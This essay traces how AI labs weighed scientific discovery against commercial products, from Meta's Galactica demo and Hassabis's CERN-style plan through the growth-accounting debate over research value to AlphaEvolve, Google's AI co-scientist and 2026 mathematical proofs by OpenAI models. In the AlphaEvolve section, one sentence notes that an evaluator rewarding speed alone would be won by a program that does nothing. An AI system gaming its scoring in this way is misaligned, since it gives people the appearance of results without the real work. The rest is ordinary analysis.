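Galactica was a set of six language models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Meta's ambition was "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks", as Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon recount in *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (2025). It was meant to summarise papers, organise information and annotate proteins. AlphaFold's team had worked on one problem, with a blind test that showed how close they were to solving it. Nobody had a comparable test for helping with science in general, which was Galactica's aim.

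Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that users could type in some text and Galactica would return a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (reproduced by the blogger Hasnain from MIT Technology Review). The output looked like a paper, but a language model learns which words are likely to come next, so it can write a perfectly formatted reference to a study that doesn't exist. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the results "alarmingly plausible nonsense". On 17 November the team thanked people for their feedback and paused the demo, though researchers could still request the models, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). LeCun complained that it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing it".

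A year later Ross Taylor, who had led the project, gave a franker account, which Willison (2023) quotes. Eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the usual number for a large language model. They were overstretched and released a base model without checks. A base model only continues text and has not yet been trained to answer questions helpfully or to decline them. The team wanted the demo partly to collect scientists' questions for that later training. Journalists asked about other things, and Taylor conceded that the team should have known better.

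Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research was too big. Users took a research project for a product that would write their papers. She also said Galactica made things up less often than other models because Meta had tuned it on scientific literature. Meta followed this lesson with its next language model, Llama, which it released in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access.

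### Why ChatGPT succeeded

ChatGPT made things up too, but OpenAI had given it extra training that Galactica lacked. People rated its answers, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. People also used it for different things. Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ in February 2023 that errors don't matter much in a chatbot meant to entertain, but that medical advice is another matter (Fulterer, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). Anyone can judge a poem by reading it, but a scientist has to look up every reference in a generated paper, and one invented reference makes the rest suspect. Galactica's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists wanted such a tool, since Meta had offered an unfinished model to the people least able to put up with its mistakes.

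In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, suggested a third reason to Hassabis. Earlier AI systems had done things that almost nobody can do, like beating the world's best Go player or predicting the shape of a protein. ChatGPT did things everyone does, such as writing an email, often not very well, and people could compare its work with their own. Hassabis agreed. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and his own lab all had language models with roughly the same capabilities at the time, and that the public's appetite for them came as a surprise.

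If he was right about the models, OpenAI's lead in late 2022 came mostly from releasing one. Google could make up that kind of lead quickly if it was willing to release its own.

### Google's answer

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". People might start asking chatbots questions they would otherwise type into Google, and search advertising paid for most of Google's work, including DeepMind's. Google and DeepMind had been working on similar systems but hadn't released them, which Fulterer attributed to safety concerns. Hassabis told her that his "research soul" was a little disappointed because the solution had turned out to be brute force, with more computing power and data. Google would build on it anyway because it gave the best result.

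In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis. He told The Verge that under the 2014 purchase agreement DeepMind was to pursue AGI and use AI to speed up scientific discovery, while Brain worked more closely with Google's products. He accepted that the merger followed ChatGPT but called the link "more indirect". He said the leaders of the various groups had discussed with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, how mature the technology had become and how much compute it would need. DeepMind also already had a team that put its research into Google's products, and most of that team's hundreds of launches had gone unnoticed.

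Still, his job had changed, and he now answered for Google's consumer AI as well as its science. In that interview he said AI was ready to come out of the lab and that he was excited about building "next generation products". Google released Gemini, the merged lab's general-purpose model, that December. It immediately put Gemini into its chatbot, Bard, in more than 170 countries and territories, and into a new phone, and planned to add it to search, Chrome and advertising (Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*). When Platformer asked about his own tests, Hassabis said he was most interested in using Gemini as a science assistant that could read papers and their graphs. By February 2026 the pressure had reversed, and Fortune credited Hassabis with making OpenAI declare a code red of its own.

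### A team closed and papers held back

Meta built a rival to AlphaFold called ESMFold. It used a language model trained on protein sequences, which let it skip the slow search for related proteins. It was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. In November 2022, the month Meta released Galactica, the team published more than 600 million predicted structures, mostly of proteins from microbes. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Meta had laid off the team of about a dozen scientists that spring.

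The newspaper presented the closure as part of a move towards AI that makes money, and the timing fits. But Meta was cutting staff across the company, in a round of layoffs that began before ChatGPT came out, so it might have closed the team anyway. Former members of the team continued the work by founding EvolutionaryScale, which in June 2024 announced $142 million in funding and a new protein model, ESM3. In November 2025 the company joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

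DeepMind kept its scientists but grew more careful about what they published. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that staff found it harder to publish results that might help competitors or show Gemini in a bad light. The company said its teams could still publish. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use, which gave the company an obvious reason for caution. Less than a year before the report, Hassabis had said on DeepMind's podcast that openness was nearly always good, except for technology that could also do harm, according to a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reported embargo went further than that exception, since its purpose was partly commercial.

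### What Hassabis would have done instead

In an August 2025 interview with the Guardian, Hassabis said he would rather have kept the technology inside research labs, worked on more projects like AlphaFold, and "maybe cured cancer or something like that". This is the earliest known version of the remark, and *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) covered the interview the next day.

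Parts of the idea are older. A few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Time's Billy Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). In July 2023 Ezra Klein's *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity's Hardest Problems. It Already Has* contrasted chatbots with systems built for science, and Hassabis told Klein that nobody had to wait for AGI to benefit from specialised systems. According to the listener's notes from August 2024, he "still" favoured a CERN for AI. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. But in none of these earlier statements did he say he wished chatbots had come later, and in July 2023 he told The Verge the opposite.

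He gave the fullest version to the video journalist Cleo Abram in April 2026 (Versolexis has an unofficial transcript). In it, the best scientists would have built AGI together in an effort like CERN, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take "a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, labs would have used the same underlying methods to build many specialised models like AlphaFold, and the public would have had new medicines, materials or energy sources.

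The plan failed, he said, because language was much easier than expected. He and his colleagues had thought they might need up to three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle concepts and abstractions, but transformers plus some reinforcement learning were enough. OpenAI scaled the method up and released the result, and every lab ended up in a "ferocious" commercial race.

When asked on DeepMind's podcast in late 2025 whether something had been lost in the change, he replied, "we lost and gained something" (Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*). He told Abram that progress is faster and that the public can use AI only three to six months behind what the labs have. He also thinks it's better for society to meet AI in steps than to have AGI arrive as a shock, and that no lab can fully understand its systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good its own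 testing is. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for iterative deployment. Whether they hold up as a case for safety is a separate dispute.

### Would Google have paid?

Google could probably have funded the specialised models. Ten more years of losses at DeepMind's 2019 rate would have come to about £4.8 billion, and twenty years to about £9.5 billion, which Google could afford.

The AGI half of the plan is more doubtful. Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024 that Gemini's first version had used roughly as much compute as GPT-4 was rumoured to have used, and that his lab would have more compute than any other that year. About half the lab's effort went into scaling and half into new ideas. Testing those ideas also takes a lot of compute, because some of them work only at large scale. Google committed these resources while defending its search business against ChatGPT.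 In a slower world it would have faced less of a threat and had less reason to spend so much.

Its promises might not have lasted two decades either. Perrigo reported that by 2025 the pledge on military use that Hassabis had secured in the sale was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied having compromised, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now download capable models. Still, the 2014 pledge had lapsed within about ten years, and his plan needed a commitment that would last longer.

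### Would rivals have waited?

In 2022, Google and DeepMind kept their chatbots in the lab, while OpenAI, which needed revenue, released ChatGPT. Meta had put Galactica online two weeks earlier. According to Hassabis, several labs had comparable models, so if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, someone else would probably have released something similar before long.

CERN's members could cooperate partly because they could not sell discoveries such as the Higgs boson. An AI lab that joins a slow joint project loses customers to any lab that stays out. Hassabis accepts this. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other big companies agreed. He said he thought so, and described a CERN for AI that would include philosophers, social scientists and economists. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the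 whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and a comment by the writer Robert Wright, who thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expected all the rivals to agree.

Governments weren't close to agreeing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a statement without enforceable commitments, and Hassabis said this kind of cooperation seemed very difficult for the world (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). In July 2026 he proposed an American-led watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). This would require less of rivals, and labs would keep competing under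 it.

He told Dwarkesh Patel that the popularity of chatbots had alerted governments and the rest of society to AI, and had opened the way to talks such as the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Before ChatGPT, few governments would have seen a reason to pay for a CERN for AI, so the release that ended his slower plan also did a lot to interest people in it.

### Did the money speed up science?

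Hassabis says the rush brought "a lot more resources" into the field and sped up progress. His lab kept doing science after the merger. It published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a start-up building fusion reactors, and helping Google's quantum computing team correct errors. These projects show that the lab's science continued after the turn to products, but DeepMind had already worked on fusion before ChatGPT, so they don't show that products paid for more of it.

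The stronger argument for putting products first is that the prospect of sales funds general-purpose models, which may also become useful for science. In February 2024 Hassabis thought they weren't yet reliable enough for that. In April 2025 he told Perrigo he was pretty sure that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carried a $1 million reward. That was a forecast from someone whose company sells such models, but his view of them had changed a great deal in fourteen months. Labs have spent so heavily on these models largely because they expect to sell them, and it's hard to name anyone who would have paid as much for science alone.

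By his own estimate, his slower plan would have delayed those models, and any science they can do, by ten or twenty years. In exchange, it was meant to produce more breakthroughs like AlphaFold sooner. The value of that trade depends on how many other problems are as well prepared for AI as protein folding was, and cancer, the example he gave, is not.

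## Scientific discovery or everyday automation: the argument over value, 2024 to 2025

Hassabis based his slower plan on the assumption that a cure for cancer matters more than a chatbot that helps people write emails. Few would disagree, but a lab's alternative to science includes all the ordinary work AI could do in every office, shop and school. In 2024 and 2025, people in the field began to argue openly about whether scientific discovery or this everyday automation would be worth more.

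### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for science. He had done research in biology and neuroscience before moving to AI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

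To work out how much those geniuses would help, Amodei borrowed an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Extra intelligence also stops helping once something else runs short, and he listed five things that could:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time however clever the experimenter.
- Some data doesn't exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
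- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only a little further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

Amodei's case for biology therefore depends on finding work limited by a lack of intelligence, and he thinks inventing new tools fits. By his rough count, biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, and these drive more than half of the field's progress. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, five to ten years would produce as many as 50 to 100 years do now. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

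Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess based on history. A small number of scientists made most of these discoveries, often the same people several times, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the successful projects were small and short of money. He also thinks many discoveries could have come years earlier, and his main example is CRISPR, which bacteria use as part of their immune system. That example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself lists. Biologists noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but worked out their purpose only in the mid-2000s, after they had sequenced enough viruses to find matches.

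He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials would also take time, though he blames much of their length on drugs that barely work. He thinks that within about a decade of powerful AI arriving, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He warned that he had not used a rigorous method to make these predictions.

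None of this meant that labs should put science ahead of products. Amodei wrote that strong market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, which was one reason he usually talked about its risks. He described AlphaFold as a narrow tool and had in mind a general-purpose model that would do everything a biologist does, including choosing the experiments. A lab that accepts his argument has good reason to build the most capable general model it can, and to sell it along the way if sales pay for the training. Hassabis had similar hopes for medicine but wanted more models like AlphaFold first.

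Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before co-founding Periodic Labs, a start-up that combines AI with physical laboratories. In September 2025 he told the New York Times that AI's main purpose was to speed up science, not to automate white-collar work.

### The case for ordinary work

In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, objected that nobody had backed this view with rigorous economics. Their article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* names Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as people who hold it, and cites an interview in which Hassabis said AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Erdil and Barnett agreed that an AI able to do all research and development, and used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they thought that such an AI could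 also do most other jobs, and that those jobs were worth more in total.

Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides growth among its causes. It starts with labour productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour. This can rise because workers have more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the workforce has more education and experience. The remaining growth is called total factor productivity, or TFP, and covers new technology but also better management, economies of scale and anything else economists haven't measured separately.

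American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, with total factor productivity (TFP) contributing about 0.8 percentage points. Official statisticians attribute roughly 0.2 points to research funded by private companies. Erdil and Barnett used a separate study to estimate that government research added another 0.2. The combined 0.4 points is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Capital deepening accounted for about half of labour productivity growth. The United States also spends more on capital than on private research, about $5 trillion a year compared with about $1 trillion.

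### Where an extra two dollars comes from

Consider a worker who produces $100 of value an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives average growth rates for American businesses outside farming from 1987 to 2024. At those rates, the same worker produces $102 an hour a year later. About 90 cents of the extra $2 comes from capital, 30 cents from a more skilled workforce and 90 cents from TFP. (These add up to $2.10 because the Bureau rounds each figure.)

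Private research accounts for 20 cents of TFP. If government research accounts for a quarter of TFP, as Erdil and Barnett assumed, it adds about 22 cents. Research would then account for 42 of the 200 cents, or 21%.

Two corrections change this a little. The Bureau's 20 cents covers only the benefits that spill over to other firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. A company's earnings from its own research, about 10 cents, are counted under capital because statisticians treat research as an asset. The estimate for government research came from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*. Their December 2025 revision lowers it to 18 cents by attributing an average of a fifth of TFP growth since the Second World War to government research.

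| Source of the extra $2 | Total | Part due to research |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 90 cents | 10 cents |
| Workforce skills | 30 cents | none counted |
| TFP | 90 cents | 38 cents |

Research now accounts for 48 cents, or 24%, so Erdil and Barnett's figure survives these corrections fairly well.

A bigger weakness of the method is that it doesn't show what would happen if research stopped. When an office replaces its typewriters with computers, the gain is counted in the 90 cents for capital, but the office could not have bought computers if nobody had invented them. In Robert Solow's 1950s theory of growth, which Jones and Summers use, investment alone can't keep raising output per person, because each further machine adds less than the last. New ideas keep investment worthwhile. Since capital earns about a third of national income, the theory implies that every cent of TFP growth eventually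 brings about half a cent of growth from extra investment. The 38 cents would bring another 19. Allowing for some overlap with the 10 cents already counted, research would then be responsible for about 60 cents, or 30% of the growth. That is one and a half times Erdil and Barnett's figure, but still well under half of the total.

### A small share and a high return

Research can be a minor source of growth and still be the best place to spend the next dollar, because the country spends so little on it. That is why Jones and Summers found such high returns to society. The returns were still large even when they assumed that half of productivity growth needs no research or investment, as when factory workers get better with practice.

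Erdil and Barnett's own figures also imply that an extra dollar spent on research labour raises output about four times as much as an extra dollar spent on labour in general. They estimate that 1% more labour across the American economy raises output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as 1% more research. But the country spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so 1% more labour costs about twenty times as much as 1% more research. Research's true advantage is probably smaller, since researchers need equipment as well as colleagues, and it would shrink as AI moved into research. Still, a lab deciding how to use its next batch of chips needs to know how much those chips would add, which the total value of the world's office work doesn't show.

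Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the effect of additional spending more directly. From the significant changes in research budgets at five American federal agencies since the Second World War, they selected those that the state of the economy had probably not caused, and tracked productivity afterwards. More money for civilian research raised productivity, and they estimate a return of 140 to 210%, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little sign of an effect from military research over the same period. Even a high return is hard for a company to support itself on when it takes this long to arrive.

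### What output statistics miss

National output is also a poor measure of medicine's value. If a drug gives a retired woman five more healthy years, the statistics record what she and others spend on the drug but mostly leave out what the years are worth to her. Jones and Summers cite another estimate by Nordhaus, who valued a life at $3 million in 1990 prices and found that longer lives had been worth more to Americans each year than the measured growth in their consumption. With Jones and Summers's formula and their cautious values for health, the return on a dollar of research rises from about $13 to about $18. This calculation credits research with longer lives, although clean water and anti-smoking campaigns also helped. Jones and Summers point out that those depended on research too.

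The largest gap in Erdil and Barnett's case is that they claimed ordinary automation was worth more socially as well as economically, but didn't put a value on longer lives. Their partial answer is that scientists need buildings, instruments, supplies and people to look after patients, and a richer, more automated economy can provide more of all of these. They therefore expect medicine to speed up mainly because AI does the work around research. Amodei wouldn't dispute the bottleneck, since he listed slow experiments as a limit himself. He thinks intelligence will increasingly make it possible to get around this, for example through faster ways to run experiments, and the two sides differ most over how quickly that can happen.

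Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would take over science early. They went through 14 tasks in an official American description of a medical scientist's job and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task was following safety procedures with toxic materials. They expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's. The list is a reasonable guide to replacing medical scientists completely, but a model that did only the six reasoning tasks could still save them a lot of time. It's a poor guide to mathematics, which doesn't involve physical tasks like handling toxic materials.

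### Altman's answer was to build enough for both

Sam Altman has taken a position between the two sides. In an early 2025 blog post, he compared AI to the transistor, a discovery whose benefits spread across almost the whole economy. Another 2025 post called scientific progress "the biggest driver of overall progress". In *Abundant Intelligence*, published on 23 September 2025, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might be able to work out how to cure cancer, or it could give every student on earth a personal tutor. A company short of compute would have to choose, he wrote, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build."

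The industry describes big data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, the second 10 gigawatts would arrive ten weeks after the first, and the choice of what to prioritize would hardly matter. But he also wrote that getting there would take years, and until then a lab has to divide up the chips it has.

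Altman's two examples also need different resources. Tutoring is mostly inference, so twice as many chips can teach about twice as many students. A cancer cure needs chips, but also cells, animals and patients. If Amodei is right about the speed of experiments, 10 gigawatts could produce promising ideas quickly, but the results of testing them would take years. Altman said "maybe" about the cure and gave no calculation. If cancer research is mainly short of laboratories, an AI lab might be able to pursue both projects with far fewer chips than he suggested, but a programme to build data centres wouldn't supply the laboratories.

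More capacity also attracts more use. In his transistor post, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year and that lower prices lead to much more use. If so, labs will keep finding new uses for their chips as fast as they add them. In August 2025, a month before he proposed the weekly gigawatt, he said that traffic to OpenAI's API had doubled within 48 hours of GPT-5's launch and that the company had run out of capacity to serve it (Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025)). Someone also has to pay for the new data centres. Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that more compute was the key to more revenue, and investors who lend on that promise will expect many of the new chips to serve paying customers.

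### Sora as a way to pay for science

About a week after that post, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Announcing it, Altman compared the moment to the arrival of ChatGPT and admitted some worry that such apps could become addictive. Critics on X asked how the app fitted with a company that wanted trillions of dollars to help cure cancer. According to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, Altman replied that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that could do science, and that almost all its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was nice to show people new products along the way, "make them smile, and hopefully make some money given all ...".

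This repeats the previous decade's case for products, this time for a product that is clearly not research. He may well have been right about the research effort, but that covers the work of OpenAI's researchers, not the chips running inference to make videos for the public.

In *Sora update #1*, a post from soon after the app's launch, Altman said that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation". People were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for tiny audiences. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, put Sora's cost at $15 million a day and its total earnings at $1.4 million. Other press estimates of the cost were as low as $1 million a day, so outsiders have little reason to trust either figure, but even at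 the lowest estimate, Sora's lifetime earnings would cover less than two days of costs. The goodwill didn't last either, as downloads fell once the novelty wore off.

Sora's failure doesn't disprove the wider argument that products can pay for research. Altman told Axios in August 2025 that OpenAI made a profit on inference and would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. If that was accurate, ChatGPT and the API were already paying for part of the next model. But OpenAI hadn't published accounts to verify this, and profit from one product can be wasted on another.

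The closure also tested the argument for building more compute. Sora had been using a lot of compute when every frontier lab was short of it for research and sales, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and OpenAI was moving its resources towards enterprise products. The video researchers would continue their work, now aimed at robotics. Altman said in a podcast interview, reported by Business Today (2026), that he loved Sora but had to concentrate compute on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research projects with little human help. Six months earlier, Altman had written that nobody wanted to choose between using compute for cancer and for tutoring. He had now made a choice about compute, but it did not directly favour either.

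### Good for society, good for business, or fastest to AGI

People who say that labs should put science first often mean that science might do the most good, make the most money, or be the quickest way to AGI. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

The case that science does the most good, at least per dollar, is strong for research as a whole. It is weaker for any particular lab because returns vary between projects. AlphaFold and Galactica were both science projects at large technology companies, but nobody would expect the same return from both.

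Scientific discovery is harder to profit from because its benefits spill over to others, as they did with AlphaFold, while a firm that automates a customer's paperwork can charge for the hours it saves. Drugs may be an exception, because a patent lets a company charge high prices for years. Erdil and Barnett concluded that labs would make more money from agents that can browse the web and run office software than from models that help Nobel-level biologists. Erdil soon had a stake in being right, since he left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He did not expect quick results, though, and in an interview that year Dwarkesh Patel asked him why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years.

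Which science a lab pursues matters a great deal for AGI. In his posts, Altman singled out faster AI research as perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI, because better models could help build still better ones. Erdil and Barnett thought that if research depended only on researchers' effort, this loop might have about even odds of accelerating on its own. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If effort and chips matter equally at the start, and one can replace the other only as easily as machines replace workers in American factories, then an unlimited number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would speed up progress only about fivefold.

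Erdil and Barnett admitted that the evidence was poor and that AI research might be unusual. If the loop does work, that is a reason to spend compute on AI research, and a lab could be fully convinced of it and still have no reason to work on proteins or materials.

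## General-purpose models begin to do science, 2025 to 2026

Erdil and Barnett treated a model that helps Nobel-level biologists and an agent that runs office software as separate products. During 2025 and 2026 the difference shrank. The models behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude started to produce new algorithms, proofs and protein designs, so money spent training an assistant could also pay for research. How far this goes depends on the science, and mostly on how its answers are checked.

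### A program that improves programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses Gemini, the same model that powers Google's chatbot, to write and rewrite computer programs.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is another program that runs and scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs, which at first contains only the bad one. It puts some of the better programs from the database into a prompt and asks the language model to change them. It then compiles and runs each new version, the evaluator scores it, and only the top-ranked correct programs enter the database for the next round to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator's scores determining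 which programs survive.

If AlphaEvolve kept only the best program, every later version would descend from it, and a different approach that scored badly at first would be dropped before it could improve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, describes two ways to avoid this. The system can let several populations of programs evolve separately, and it can keep good programs of varying length and complexity.

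Google used AlphaEvolve on its own machines as well as on mathematics. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication code among its uses. The matrix code matters for training Gemini, which consists largely of multiplying enormous grids of numbers. The chips have to split each grid into blocks that fit in their memory, and some ways of splitting are much faster than others. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing the blocks, with running time as the score. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported that its rules made the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken about a twentieth of the training time. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1% cut would save $1 million, and Google can use the same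 rules again. AlphaEvolve's new scheduling program also recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, which both products and research could then use.

The language model doesn't have to be right often, since the evaluator discards the failures. The results therefore depend mostly on the evaluator. If it rewards speed without checking the answer, the highest-scoring program will be one that does nothing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system did with their first attempt.

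### A tournament of hypotheses

Nobody can write an evaluator like that for an idea about what causes a disease, so Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses the language model as the judge. A scientist types in a research goal. Some copies of Gemini read the literature and propose hypotheses, while others look for flaws in them. The model then compares the hypotheses in pairs, arguing for each side before picking a winner, and every hypothesis gets a chess-style rating. The system reworks the highest-rated ideas and enters them again.

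A high rating from Gemini doesn't show that an idea is correct, so the researchers also ran laboratory tests. For one test, they asked the system for existing compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They tried three suggestions that had no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). One of them, KIRA6, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in three cell lines at low concentrations.

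This is a real result from a hypothesis the system proposed, but an early one. No regulator has approved KIRA6, a research compound, as a medicine, and many substances that harm cancer cells in a dish never help a patient. Testing each suggestion also took a laboratory, cells and people, whereas AlphaEvolve can discard thousands of bad programs overnight.

### Mathematics in 2026

OpenAI's first big announcement about research mathematics was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had only found solutions that others had already published.

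The next announcements held up. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September an internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Hassabis's forecast that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem thus came true within seventeen months, though at OpenAI rather than his own lab.

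On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Most of the results were general proofs rather than single counterexamples. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of papers in computer science alone.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns the problem of colouring a set of points from a fixed palette. Each rule links two points, and for every colour the first might have, it allows exactly one colour for the second. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, finding the colours is easy, because one point's colour determines its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours', and so on. If a few rules can't be satisfied, this method fails, because one wrong colour makes the colours that follow from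 it wrong too. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from cases where hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The conjecture matters because many practical problems reduce to it. One is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets computers verify mathematical proofs.

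Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the proof introduced a completely new kind of code, which she called "some alien craziness", and that the paper was so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. Aaronson thought that almost none of the October proofs had yet been understood by any human. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how three other computer scientists heard rumours that a proof was coming and rushed out a milestone result of their own.

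**The exponent of matrix multiplication.** The school method for multiplying two n by n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had got the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many expected 2 to be the true value. On 2 October OpenAI's model produced a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Soon afterwards, Rafael Pass found his own proof of the result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

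On 24 November the company released a 111-page paper which proves that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But other results released the same day set a minimum size for such networks, and enough shrinking would take them below it, so the faster method can't exist. A Lean formalisation covers the exponent.

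Maier also notes that this changes nothing in practical computing, because the exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large grids. AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train through new blocking rules of almost no mathematical interest, not through the answer to a famous fifty-year-old question.

**The invariant subspace problem.** An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator has at least one line whose points all stay on it. A Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with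 no such subspace in more general spaces, but the question for Hilbert spaces stayed open.

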